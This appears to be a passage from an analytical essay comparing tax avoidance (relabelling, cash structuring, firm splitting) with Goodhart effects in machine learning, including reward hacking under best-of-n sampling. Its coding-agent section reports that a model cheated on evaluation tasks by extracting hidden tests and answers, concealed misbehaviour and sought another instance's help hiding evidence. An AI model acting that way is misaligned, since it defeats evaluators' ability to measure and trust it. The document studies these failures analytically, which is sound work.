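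*Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can do worse than a random pick even when errors are normal rather than heavy-tailed, provided that the errors vary most where the goal is lowest. A tax rule would have this fault if it were least accurate for the arrangements that should be taxed most heavily. Hard-to-value assets might be an example, if their owners also tend to be the people the legislature most wants to tax.

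### What the errors in tax rules look like

None of these papers measures the errors in a tax code, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list the tails of real metrics as future work. Evidence that a few people receive most of the gains from planning would not settle the question. A 1% error is worth more on a large income than on a small one, so unequal incomes alone would concentrate the gains. A proper test would, for one taxpayer, compare the bill under each available option with the tax that should be due under that option.

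Among the European banks that shrink at year-end, a few of the largest cut their scores far more than the average bank did, which hints at concentration. However, those banks were altering a figure unrelated to tax rather than choosing among options.

A tax bill seldom goes below zero, so an error in a tax rule can rarely save the taxpayer more than the tax she ought to pay. In most cases, this limit rules out a true power law for the errors. Errors may also be concentrated in a few arrangements, because legislatures work with categories and cutoffs, and a rule can be exactly right for most arrangements but exempt one by mistake.

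The table below compares average shortfalls for three kinds of error. The deserved tax is always 10,000, and the standard deviation of the errors is about 1,000. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is unbounded and so is included only for comparison. In the last column, each option independently has a 1% chance of being exempted by mistake and is otherwise taxed correctly.

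| Options | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Occasional mistaken exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,540 | 1,460 | 960 |
| 100 | 2,510 | 3,620 | 6,340 |
| 1,000 | 3,240 | 8,020 | 10,000 |

With 10 options, the shape of the errors matters little, and the taxpayer would slightly prefer the normal ones. With 1,000, she almost always finds an exemption and pays nothing. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a fault confined to the top 1% of cases has little effect until someone compares about 100 cases. The mistaken exemptions cost only 100 per taxpayer while people choose for reasons other than tax. They would therefore hardly show up in a revenue forecast based on ordinary behaviour, though an adviser who has compared hundreds of arrangements would know about them.

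The last column is probably closest to how statutes go wrong, but that is a judgement about drafting and not a measurement.

### Best-of-n sampling

The machine-learning counterpart is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The reward model has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is a proxy for what people would prefer. Nobody edits the answers or trains the language model further. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

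Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements at OpenAI in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then select answers by the proxy score and check them against the gold score.

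To measure how hard they were selecting, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers differ in distribution from unselected ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they fitted the average gold score R with

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

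R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose its formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which means that the gold score held up better under heavy selection.

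If the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the observed fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. It attributes the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional Goodhart. Adversarial effects were not expected, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

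"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that causal Goodhart would behave much like the regressional kind. Its example is a reward model that favours long answers because length and quality share a cause, such as informativeness. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal, because best-of-n selects among answers without intervening on any of them.

Later work has mostly asked when the fall begins. Khalaf and colleagues argue that as n increases, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Gui and colleagues are more cautious, and prove that quality turns no more often than the underlying relationship between an answer's rank and its quality. *Tail Competition* gives a rough formula for problems with right and wrong answers. If the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have μ_w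 and σ_w, then *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) puts the turning point near

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

when right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Suppose the means differ by 1. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, n* is about 7, and if they differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. A small change in the spread of the errors can therefore decide whether anyone ever encounters the problem.

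The fall seems to be uncommon at moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined public data covering five tasks and many reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, no reward model given both question and answer showed a statistically supported fall. One given only the answers did best at n = 4 and lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by n = 256. These results do not rule out a fall at larger n.

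Two theoretical papers also suggest that selection is fairly mild. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) respond to earlier work that found best-of-n statistically inferior. They measure how often the chosen answer beats a reference answer, and find best-of-n optimal on that measure if the developer sets n well, although too large an n still leads to reward hacking. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures under one class of heavy-tailed rewards, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not.

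Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) come closest to the tax arithmetic in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. They liken reward optimization to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy information about which is largest. The carpenter's problem is nearly the same, except that her noisy information is a tax bill, and she keeps any money the noise saves her.

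### The objection that this is only irreducible error

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart doesn't belong in the classification. If a seven-foot player is on average better than a six-foot one, height remains as good a measure once you start selecting on it. Choosing the tallest player won't find you the best one, but only because height was never a perfect guide. The post proposes reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond this irreducible error. It concedes that people may underestimate how far even highly correlated quantities diverge at the extremes.

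The objection is largely right statistically. If errors are normally distributed, a given drop in the bill indicates the same drop in deserved tax, however low the bill already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's falling correlation does not refute this, since correlations usually fall over a narrower range, an effect the post sets aside as a technicality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional effect as apparently the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score by the error it probably contains.

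In law, though, the statistical regularity between the rule and the revenue does collapse. Before people start planning, the rule collects the right amount on average, and the treasury can rely on that. Once everyone picks the cheapest of 10 options, it collects 1,540 too little from each of them. The irreducible error averaged zero and the shortfall does not, so this is a failure beyond irreducible error, as the post's definition requires.

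The Bayesian remedy also works less well for a legislature than for a basketball coach. Suppose half the taxpayers have one option and the other half have 100. The average shortfall is about 1,250, which the legislature can recover by adding 1,250 to every bill. The increase doesn't change which option is cheapest, so total revenue is right again. But people with one option now overpay by 1,250 on average, and people with 100 still underpay by about as much. To correct each bill separately, the tax authority would have to know how many options each person had considered.

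### How close the counterpart is

In both cases, someone compares candidates that already exist or are freely available, takes the one with the best score, and gets more error than a random choice would contain. The results about tails also apply to both, because they depend only on how goal and error are distributed.

The main difference is who the error harms. A developer who selects a bad answer has a worse product, so they have a reason to stop before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding that point. The taxpayer profits from the error, and her only reasons to stop are the cost of looking further and the inconvenience of an arrangement that doesn't suit her. Also, few people compare anything like 60,000 business forms, and the errors on similar forms are likely to be correlated.

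Regressional Goodhart therefore matches ordinary planning closely, and more closely than best-of-n as a whole does, since Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their curves mainly to an extremal effect. The comparison is hardest to test on the legal side, because no one can look up the tax that a carpenter's company ought to pay the way Gao and colleagues could look up the gold score of every answer.

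## Relabelling a transaction without changing its substance

If the carpenter changes only the name on her invoices, she has the same business under a new label. Recharacterization does something similar with a transaction's legal form. (Lawyers also use the word for the tax authority's reply, which is to tax the transaction under the form the authority thinks it deserves.)

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification would treat relabelling a transaction as causal Goodhart by metric manipulation, the same heading under which they put the basic cobra effect. For a legal label, the overlooked cause that the agent changes may be a contract or a short-lived company. They do not discuss legal forms, however, and their definition requires everything except the metric to stay the same, while a contract or a company nearly always changes something else, even if only who can sue whom.

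### A company that lasted six days

The classic American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a US Supreme Court decision written by Justice Sutherland. Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation. United owned 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation, which by 1928 it could sell at a large profit. The Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) explains that if United sold the shares and paid her the proceeds as a dividend, United would owe tax on its gain and Gregory would owe a surtax on the dividend.

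Gregory found another route in the Revenue Act of 1928. A shareholder who received new shares under a plan of "reorganization" owed no tax at that point. The Act's definition of reorganization included a transfer of all or part of a corporation's assets to another corporation, if the first corporation or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory's plan followed this definition step by step.

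1. On 18 September 1928, she formed the Averill Corporation in Delaware.
2. On 20 September, United transferred its Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. (The Supreme Court's account implies the 21st.)
3. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to Gregory, its only shareholder.
4. On the same day, she sold them for $133,333.33.

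Averill never did any other business. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who heads the US tax authority, disregarded Averill and treated the Monitor shares as a dividend from United. Steenhagen (1932) gives the figures for both views in *Gregory v. Commissioner*, the first decision in the dispute.

| | Gregory's return | The Commissioner's view |
|---|---|---|
| What took place | A reorganization, then the winding-up of Averill | A dividend from United |
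| Value Gregory received | $133,333.33 | $133,333.33 |
| Cost she could subtract | $57,325.45 | None |
| Taxable amount | $76,007.88 | $133,333.33 |
| Treatment | 66% under the capital gains provision | All as a dividend |

The cost in the middle column is the part of her $350,000 that she attributed to the Monitor shares. The 66% reflects the 3,300 shares in United she had held for more than two years. The Commissioner demanded another $10,678.16 in tax, about 8% of the sale price.

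That sum comes from comparing two labels for what Gregory did. It doesn't measure the revenue the government lost to the plan, because without the plan she might have left the Monitor shares in United. The Commissioner also had a choice about how to define the "substance" of the transaction. He treated United as having handed over the shares themselves, but he could have treated it as having sold them and paid Gregory in cash. That would have given her the same money and made United owe tax as well, although the case concerned only her own tax.

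### Three rulings on the same facts

Nobody disputed the facts, so the courts only had to decide whether the label fitted. Steenhagen, writing for the Board of Tax Appeals, ruled for Gregory. He reasoned that Averill had issued its shares, held the Monitor stock and distributed it, and that its short life did not make it any less a company. He argued that judges should read the statute literally because Congress had regulated corporate transactions in such detail, and added that the same rules would favour the government in some cases and the taxpayer in others. He was defending what Schauer calls entrenchment.

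The Second Circuit reversed the decision. The judges agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation. But they held that a transaction can match the dictionary definition of every word in a statute and still not be what Congress meant to cover, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words.

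The Supreme Court upheld that result. Sutherland conceded that "a new and valid corporation was created" and that Gregory had followed the terms of the definition. But he read "reorganization" as the reorganization of a business. The transfer had nothing to do with the business of either company, so he called the undertaking a conveyance "masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

The case became an authority for the doctrines of business purpose and substance over form, which US courts use to look past a transaction's label. In a review of an article by the tax scholar David Elkins, who calls the case a red herring, Layser (2023) summarizes the traditional reading, in which the Court was unimpressed by Gregory's motives. But Sutherland wrote in the opinion that her wish to save tax would not have mattered if she had carried out a real reorganization.

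This distinction matters for sorting schemes by Goodhart effect. A test of motive could also disqualify the carpenter who forms a real company because companies pay less tax. Sutherland asked instead whether what the label described had happened. In the model's terms, he asked whether G had moved along with M, and he found that only M had. Without Averill, Gregory would still have ended up with the Monitor shares and sold them at the same price.

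### Vans with temporary seats

An importer can do with physical goods something similar to what Gregory did with paperwork. The US tariff schedule set a duty on the vehicles in the Ford case of 2.5% if they were "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25% if they were for the transport of goods. The duty on a van with a customs value of $20,000 would be $500 under the first heading and $5,000 under the second.

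From 2009, Ford imported the Transit Connect, a small vehicle, from its factory in Turkey. Ford sold it as a passenger wagon and a two-seat cargo van, but both versions arrived at American ports with a second row of seats. *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (Wallach, 2019), an opinion of the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, describes how the cargo version reached its buyers.

1. Ford contracted with a company at the port to remove and discard all the second-row seats, before anyone had ordered or built the vans in dispute.
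2. Ford built each van to order, with rear seats, seat belts, child locks and carpeted footwells. One digit of the identification number showed which vehicles were due for conversion.
3. Once a van had cleared customs, but before it left the port, workers unbolted the rear seats and took out the belts. They covered the footwell with a steel panel, laid a cargo mat, and replaced the side windows of some vans with solid panels.
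4. The customer received a van with two seats.

US Customs found that removing the rear seats took less than a minute, and covering the floor took less than five.

Ford also made the seats cheaper. It started with seats much like those in the wagon, then dropped the head restraints and the folding mechanism. A later version lost four of its seven seatback wires and the black paint on the visible parts of its frame. Ford's engineers concluded that neither the missing wires nor a cheaper fabric affected compliance with safety standards. Ford's stated aim was to cut costs, but a proxy also tends to degrade this way under optimization. The seat kept the features that might make it count as a seat and lost much of what a passenger would have noticed. Since every Transit Connect arrived with rear seats, having them no longer helped distinguish passenger vehicles from cargo vans.

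Customs began investigating in February 2012 and ruled in January 2013 that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford challenged the ruling over a single entry at the port of Baltimore, dated 26 December 2011. The Court of International Trade sided with Ford in 2017. It judged the van as imported, held that the later removal of the seats did not matter, and called the practice legitimate tariff engineering, which means designing goods to qualify for a lower duty.

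The Federal Circuit reversed that decision on 7 June 2019. Wallach accepted that much of the van's structure supported Ford's case, since the van had the chassis and drivetrain of the Ford Focus, a passenger car. But he held that "principally designed" refers to intended use, so Customs could ask why Ford had made each design choice. Ford's own research had found that the vehicle had little appeal for personal use, and its brochures sold the two-seat version as a cargo van. The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal on 29 June 2020, according to *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, a web page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had urged the Court to hear it.

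Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs lawyer's blog, argues that the court confused design with use. Ford had deliberately put seats and footwells where they obstructed cargo, which no competent engineer would do in a vehicle designed mainly for cargo. On this view, Ford had designed an easily converted passenger vehicle, which was "a real thing not a disguise or artifice".

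The argument is right that the van at the port differed physically from the van on the road, but it is weaker on the purpose of that difference, because the seats served neither passengers nor cargo. The post's better point is that physical features give importers more certainty, because they can check these for themselves, while a rule that also depends on intended use is harder to apply. A court that makes a label harder to manipulate may therefore make it less predictable for everyone else.

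Ford's seats resemble the restaurant chairs that go into storage on the day of the count, except that Ford added seats for the measurement instead of removing them. The case is also close to designing a product to fall outside a category, but it belongs with relabelling because Ford removed the features that determined the van's classification as soon as Customs had classified it.

UPI (2024) reported that Ford agreed on 11 March 2024 to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, which covered more than 160,000 vehicles. This sum doesn't show how much duty Ford saved by using the seats, because it also settled separate claims that Ford had understated the value of some vehicles. Business Today (2024) quotes Ford as disputing many of the government's characterizations and admitting no liability.

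### A loan in place of shares

Company taxes commonly let a firm deduct the interest it pays to lenders but not the dividends it pays to shareholders, so an owner has a reason to call her investment a loan. Suppose she puts 1,000,000 into her company and takes out 60,000 a year. The company earns 100,000 a year and pays 25% tax on its profits.

| | Investment as shares | Investment as a loan at 6% |
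|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest and tax | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Interest deducted | 0 | 60,000 |
| Taxable profit | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Company tax | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Paid to the owner | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Left in the company | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The company has the same customers and costs either way, and the owner receives the same payment, but the company's tax bill falls by 15,000. (If she pays more tax on interest than on dividends, her own bill offsets part of the saving.)

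Neither this arithmetic nor the two court cases can show how much activity people relabel when the tax treatment changes. Courts see only the schemes that officials notice and contest. To estimate the amount properly, researchers would need to compare the periods before and after a rule change, as Naylor and colleagues did for banks. They would also have to check that payments and risks stayed the same when the label changed, to avoid counting people who had really changed their business.

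### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

The nearest counterpart in machine learning involves coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Developers often judge an agent's work with automated tests. The tests are a proxy, because they check a limited number of cases and the developer wants a program that works in general. If the agent learns which answers will pass the tests, it can write a program that returns those answers without solving the problem.

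In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were over 100 coding tasks, which take a human between a few minutes and a full day.

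METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model recovered hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to learn about tests it was not meant to see.

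The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate is more than twenty times higher under the last method than under the first, although the model did the same work. An evaluator who counts a cheating attempt as a success is accepting its form, as the Board of Tax Appeals accepted Averill, while one who counts it as a failure is looking past the form, as the Commissioner did.

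Looking past the form does not establish what would have happened otherwise. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, just as Gregory might have taken no dividend at all. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids having to assume an outcome, but it leaves METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions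 as a result.

Presentation can also sway a grader. In Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model that favours long answers selects among existing answers. If a language model instead learns to pad its answers because padding raises the score, it is manipulating the metric. This case is closer to Gregory's than hidden tests are, because the grader receives the whole answer. Gregory's plan also depended on the authorities giving weight to a form that was plainly empty on the agreed facts.

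### Rights and risks that come with a legal form

The comparison is weakest where a legal form has practical consequences. Suppose the company that borrowed from its owner fails with 400,000 left and 600,000 owed to its suppliers. If she holds shares, the suppliers take all 400,000 and she gets nothing. If she holds a loan of 1,000,000 that ranks equally with their claims, the money is divided in proportion to the debts, so she receives 250,000 and the suppliers receive 150,000.

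The loan and the shares paid her the same while the company prospered, but the outcomes would have differed if it had failed, and the suppliers bore a risk that the tax figures did not show. Whether the loan was only a relabelling therefore depends on how likely failure was and whether she would have enforced her claim. A loan from an unrelated bank would clearly have been more than a relabelling.

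Averill, by contrast, created almost no such facts. It was a valid company that owned the Monitor shares for a few days, and in principle someone could have sued it then. But it traded with nobody, and Gregory controlled the shares before, during and after its existence. Ford's vans fall in between. Each van had real seats and belts while it passed through customs, but no buyer received those seats or belts.

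Manheim and Garrabrant's definition exactly fits their example of a teacher who changes grades, which alters only the record. The definition fits Averill well but the owner's loan only loosely. If the loan makes the owner bear a lender's risks, and the legislature meant to favour people who bear them, her choice serves the legislature's goal and is not a Goodhart effect.

Test-gaming can produce more than an altered score. An agent may write a real program that handles the tested inputs correctly and fails on everything else. Such a program has some use, just as a thinly funded company has some assets. But the agent gains nothing comparable to a lender's claim and takes on no obligation that a third party could enforce. The useful comparison is therefore with legal forms that have almost no substance.

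### Avoidance or evasion

By the standard in the IRS handbook, an avoider does not conceal or misrepresent. Gregory disclosed the transactions on her return and claimed a treatment for them, so what she did was avoidance, even though she lost. In an older case, *Bradley v. Commissioner*, also decided by the Board of Tax Appeals, James (1924) drew the line elsewhere, writing that a plan succeeds as avoidance if the taxpayer really operates outside the reach of the tax, and fails if he "merely screens an operation by making it seem the thing it is not".

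Relabelling can pass the IRS's test and fail James's, because someone can disclose every fact and still mislabel the transaction. It is also a risky kind of avoidance, since a label is a statement that may turn out to be false. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*, Ford's import papers declared the vans to be vehicles principally designed for the transport of persons. The Court of International Trade held that this description was correct, but the Federal Circuit disagreed. The department accused Ford of "sham representations", but noted that the claims were only allegations and that nobody had determined liability.

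For coding agents, the answer depends on what the task permits and what the agent reports. The table below applies the IRS's distinction to some simple cases. The classification is not METR's.

| What the agent does | Closer legal counterpart |
|---|---|
| Writes a program that works only for the tested cases, and reports this | Avoidance |
| Writes the same program and claims that it works in general | Evasion |
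| Exploits a flaw that the instructions leave open, and discloses it | Avoidance |
| Uses a method that the instructions forbid | Evasion |
| Alters the recorded result | Evasion |

METR's two examples are closer to evasion. The Revenue Act was public, and Gregory was entitled to plan around it. METR had hidden the tests and the expected answer so that the model would have to solve the tasks without them. Obtaining them was more like breaking into an examiner's office than reading a statute closely.

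The evidence on concealment supports the same conclusion but is less specific. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that the model tried to hide what it had done during testing. METR, drawing on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI reported, says that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but does not say that it hid its cheating in the timed tasks. One of the incidents OpenAI reported involved attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's document on the model acknowledges cases of cheating and fabrication.

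Avoidance and evasion call for different remedies. When the facts are in the open, as they were in *Gregory*, a court can reinterpret the rule or a legislature can rewrite it. An inspector has to uncover evasion first, because a better rule achieves little while the facts are hidden. METR's scores depend heavily on its ability to detect cheating, and METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

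Relabelling and test-gaming both produce the sign of success without the success itself. The comparison is close when an agent openly submits work that satisfies the tests and little else, or when a padded answer persuades a grader. It is poor when an agent breaks into hidden tests or misreports its work, because that is closer to evasion. The comparison also fails when a new legal form makes someone bear a real risk, because altering a test score never does that.

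## Splitting one transaction into parts

Unlike recharacterization, which changes a transaction's name, splitting keeps the name and divides the transaction into parts, so that officials measure several small amounts instead of one large one.

Let T(x) be the burden that the law puts on a quantity x. The burden may be a tax, some paperwork or unwelcome attention. Someone who divides x into parts x₁, …, xₙ gains when

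T(x) > T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ) + K,

where K is the cost of splitting. The table below applies four imaginary charges to a cash deposit of 27,000 and leaves K out.

| Charge on each deposit | One deposit of 27,000 | Three deposits of 9,000 | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the amount | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| 500 if the amount exceeds 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1% up to 10,000 and 3% on the rest | 610 | 270 | 340 |
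| A fee of 20 plus 1% of the amount | 290 | 330 | −40 |

Splitting a transaction gains nothing under a flat percentage, because 2% of each part adds up to 2% of the whole. Splitting helps when there is a cutoff or a rate that rises with the amount. A fixed fee per deposit gives people a reason to combine their deposits instead.

Let T(a) be the charge on an amount a. Splitting a transaction never changes the total charge only if T is additive, meaning that T(a + b) = T(a) + T(b) for all amounts a and b. Any additive charge that never goes below zero is a flat percentage. Dividing 100 into 100 equal parts shows that T(100) is 100 times T(1), and finer divisions determine the charge on every other amount in the same way. A legislature that exempts small amounts, or taxes large ones at a higher rate, therefore creates a reason to split.

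The cost K limits how much people split their deposits. Suppose that each extra deposit takes time and trouble worth 50. Under the second charge in the table, someone with 100,000 needs ten deposits and comes out 50 ahead, but anyone with more than 110,000 is better off paying the 500. Splitting therefore weakens a cutoff most for amounts moderately above it.

### Which Goodhart effect this is

The second charge resembles an American rule that requires banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A bank reports a single deposit of $27,000, but if the customer makes three deposits of $9,000 and the bank looks at each one separately, it reports none of them.

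The metric M is the size of one deposit, but the goal G depends on the total. The rule effectively compares the largest deposit with the cutoff, and a depositor can make the largest deposit as small as she likes without changing the total.

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss splitting, but it fits their category of causal Goodhart by an intermediary intervention. The amount of cash a person has normally determines how much she deposits at a time, which determines whether the bank reports it. A person who splits her cash changes the size of each deposit without changing the total. Metric manipulation fits less well, since each deposit is real and the bank records it accurately.

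### Cash structuring and *Ratzlaf*

Congress made this form of splitting, known as structuring, a crime in 1986. The statute, 31 U.S.C. 5324, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the bank's duty to report.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack in Reno, Nevada, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of that size, but not a payment by cashier's check, which a bank issues against its own funds. Banks must also report large cash purchases of these checks, so Ratzlaf went from bank to bank in the casino's limousine and bought a check for less than $10,000 at each.

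Justice Blackmun's dissent adds that each check was for $9,500. At some banks Ratzlaf and his wife each tried to buy a check, learned that this would require a report, and cancelled. Those banks were adding the couple's purchases together, so splitting worked only across banks. Ratzlaf paid off $76,000 of his debt with the checks, equal to eight checks.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf after the trial judge told the jurors that, to be guilty, he had to know about the banks' duty to report but did not have to know that splitting was illegal. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause covered only people who violated the statute "willfully", and Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that this word required a defendant to know that splitting was illegal.

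Ginsburg argued that splitting is not always sinister. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might split deposits for fear that a report would attract burglars. She also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court had said that a man who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the duty by paying with two $10 checks. Blackmun replied that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that large cash transactions are regulated and is deliberately withholding information from the government.

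Ratzlaf and the man with two $10 checks exploited the same weakness in a rule, but only Ratzlaf was subject to a second rule against exploiting it.

Ginsburg wrote that Congress could have left out the willfulness requirement. Section 5324 now has its own penalty clause, which doesn't mention willfulness. In FindLaw's copy of the section, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (last updated January 2024), the clause applies to "whoever violates this section" and allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Under this wording, the shopkeeper is guilty even if she earned her money legally and has never heard of the offence.

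Unlike Sutherland's test in *Gregory*, section 5324 makes a person's purpose decisive even when the transaction is real. This test is necessary because a shop that takes in $9,500 twice a week has the same bank records as one that splits larger takings into deposits of that size.

The amount of cash is itself only a proxy, since Congress mainly wanted to catch people laundering the proceeds of crime. Ginsburg noted that the government never claimed Ratzlaf's cash came from an unlawful source. Ratzlaf clearly defeated the reporting rule, but he may not have defeated its main purpose.

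### Companies divided to stay under a tax limit

Court cases do not show how common splitting is. Japan's introduction of a value-added tax in April 1989 allows an estimate.

The tax was 3%. A company normally subtracted the tax it had paid on its inputs from the tax it collected on its sales. If its annual sales two years earlier were no more than 500 million yen (about $3.3 million), it could instead use a simplified method, which for most industries treated inputs as 80% of sales, so the company owed 0.6% of sales. Suppose a company has annual sales of 1 billion yen and its inputs actually make up 65% of sales, roughly the average in manufacturing. Under the normal method, it owes 1.05% of sales, or 10.5 million yen. If it were instead two companies with sales of 500 million yen each, each would owe 3 million yen under the simplified method, so splitting saves 4.5 million yen a year.

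Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied whether large firms "masquerade" as several small ones by incorporating parts of the business separately. An earlier version with the same title, Onji (2006), gives fuller figures and describes a trucking group that founded a subsidiary in November 1988, while the tax bill was passing through parliament. The new subsidiary had the same address, telephone number and company representative as an existing one, and their combined sales were 529 million yen, just over the limit.

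To see whether this was typical, Onji used a survey of Japan's publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries, which covered 13,760 companies in 1988 and 15,901 in 1990. He reweighted the 1990 companies to match those of 1988 in characteristics such as age, industry and number of workers. The share with sales between 400 and 500 million yen rose from 3.5% to 3.8%, and the share between 500 million and 1 billion fell from 13.1% to 12.4%. A company in the second range can bring all its sales under the limit by splitting in two. Onji found no such shift between 1998 and 2000, when the limit was no longer 500 million.

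These figures do not show how the companies got below the limit, since some may have held their sales down. Onji therefore looked at 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. A subsidiary founded in the two years after the tax began was 7.3 percentage points more likely to be under the limit than one founded before July 1988, the earliest that firms could have anticipated the tax. He estimated that tax avoidance accounted for 10.7% of the new companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991, or 12.7% by another method.

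Japan's economic boom could have led to many new companies anyway. Comparing small new companies with large ones removes much of that problem, as long as the boom did not favour small companies. Industries with more to gain from the simplified method did not, on average, respond more strongly, which is harder to explain. Onji had only industry averages for the size of the gain, and he suggests that businesses in those industries may cost more to split. Small parent companies did respond more strongly than large ones.

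The cost of splitting also helps explain which divisions firms separated. Transport divisions are fairly independent of the rest of a company, and Onji attributes 23% of the tax benefits that transport subsidiaries received to splitting, compared with 3.4% across all industries. That 3.4% came to 22 billion yen in 1990, or about 0.5% of the tax's revenue. Most of the lost revenue went to companies that would have been under the limit without splitting and gained because the assumed 80% was too generous. Japan's rules against splitting were also loose, so splitting might be less common where the rules are stricter.

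### Public contracts cut into smaller lots

Officials can split transactions too. The Open Contracting Partnership (2020) reports that a Spanish public authority spent €49,000 on kitchen supplies in the summer of 2018, when purchases of goods over €15,000 required an open tender. The authority signed six smaller contracts with the same company in under two months. One was for two ovens, another was for a fridge, and the others included a dishwasher, the kitchen table and a water heater.

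Spain had an aggregation rule, which adds the parts of a transaction together. An authority could not award one company several small contracts that together exceeded the limit, according to *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law to avoid competitive tendering* (2020), an investigation by the Spanish foundation Civio. Civio's *Minor contracts* counts more than 6,500 awards that broke this rule in the first seven months of 2019. An authority could split a purchase without breaking the rule by buying the ovens from one company and the fridge from another.

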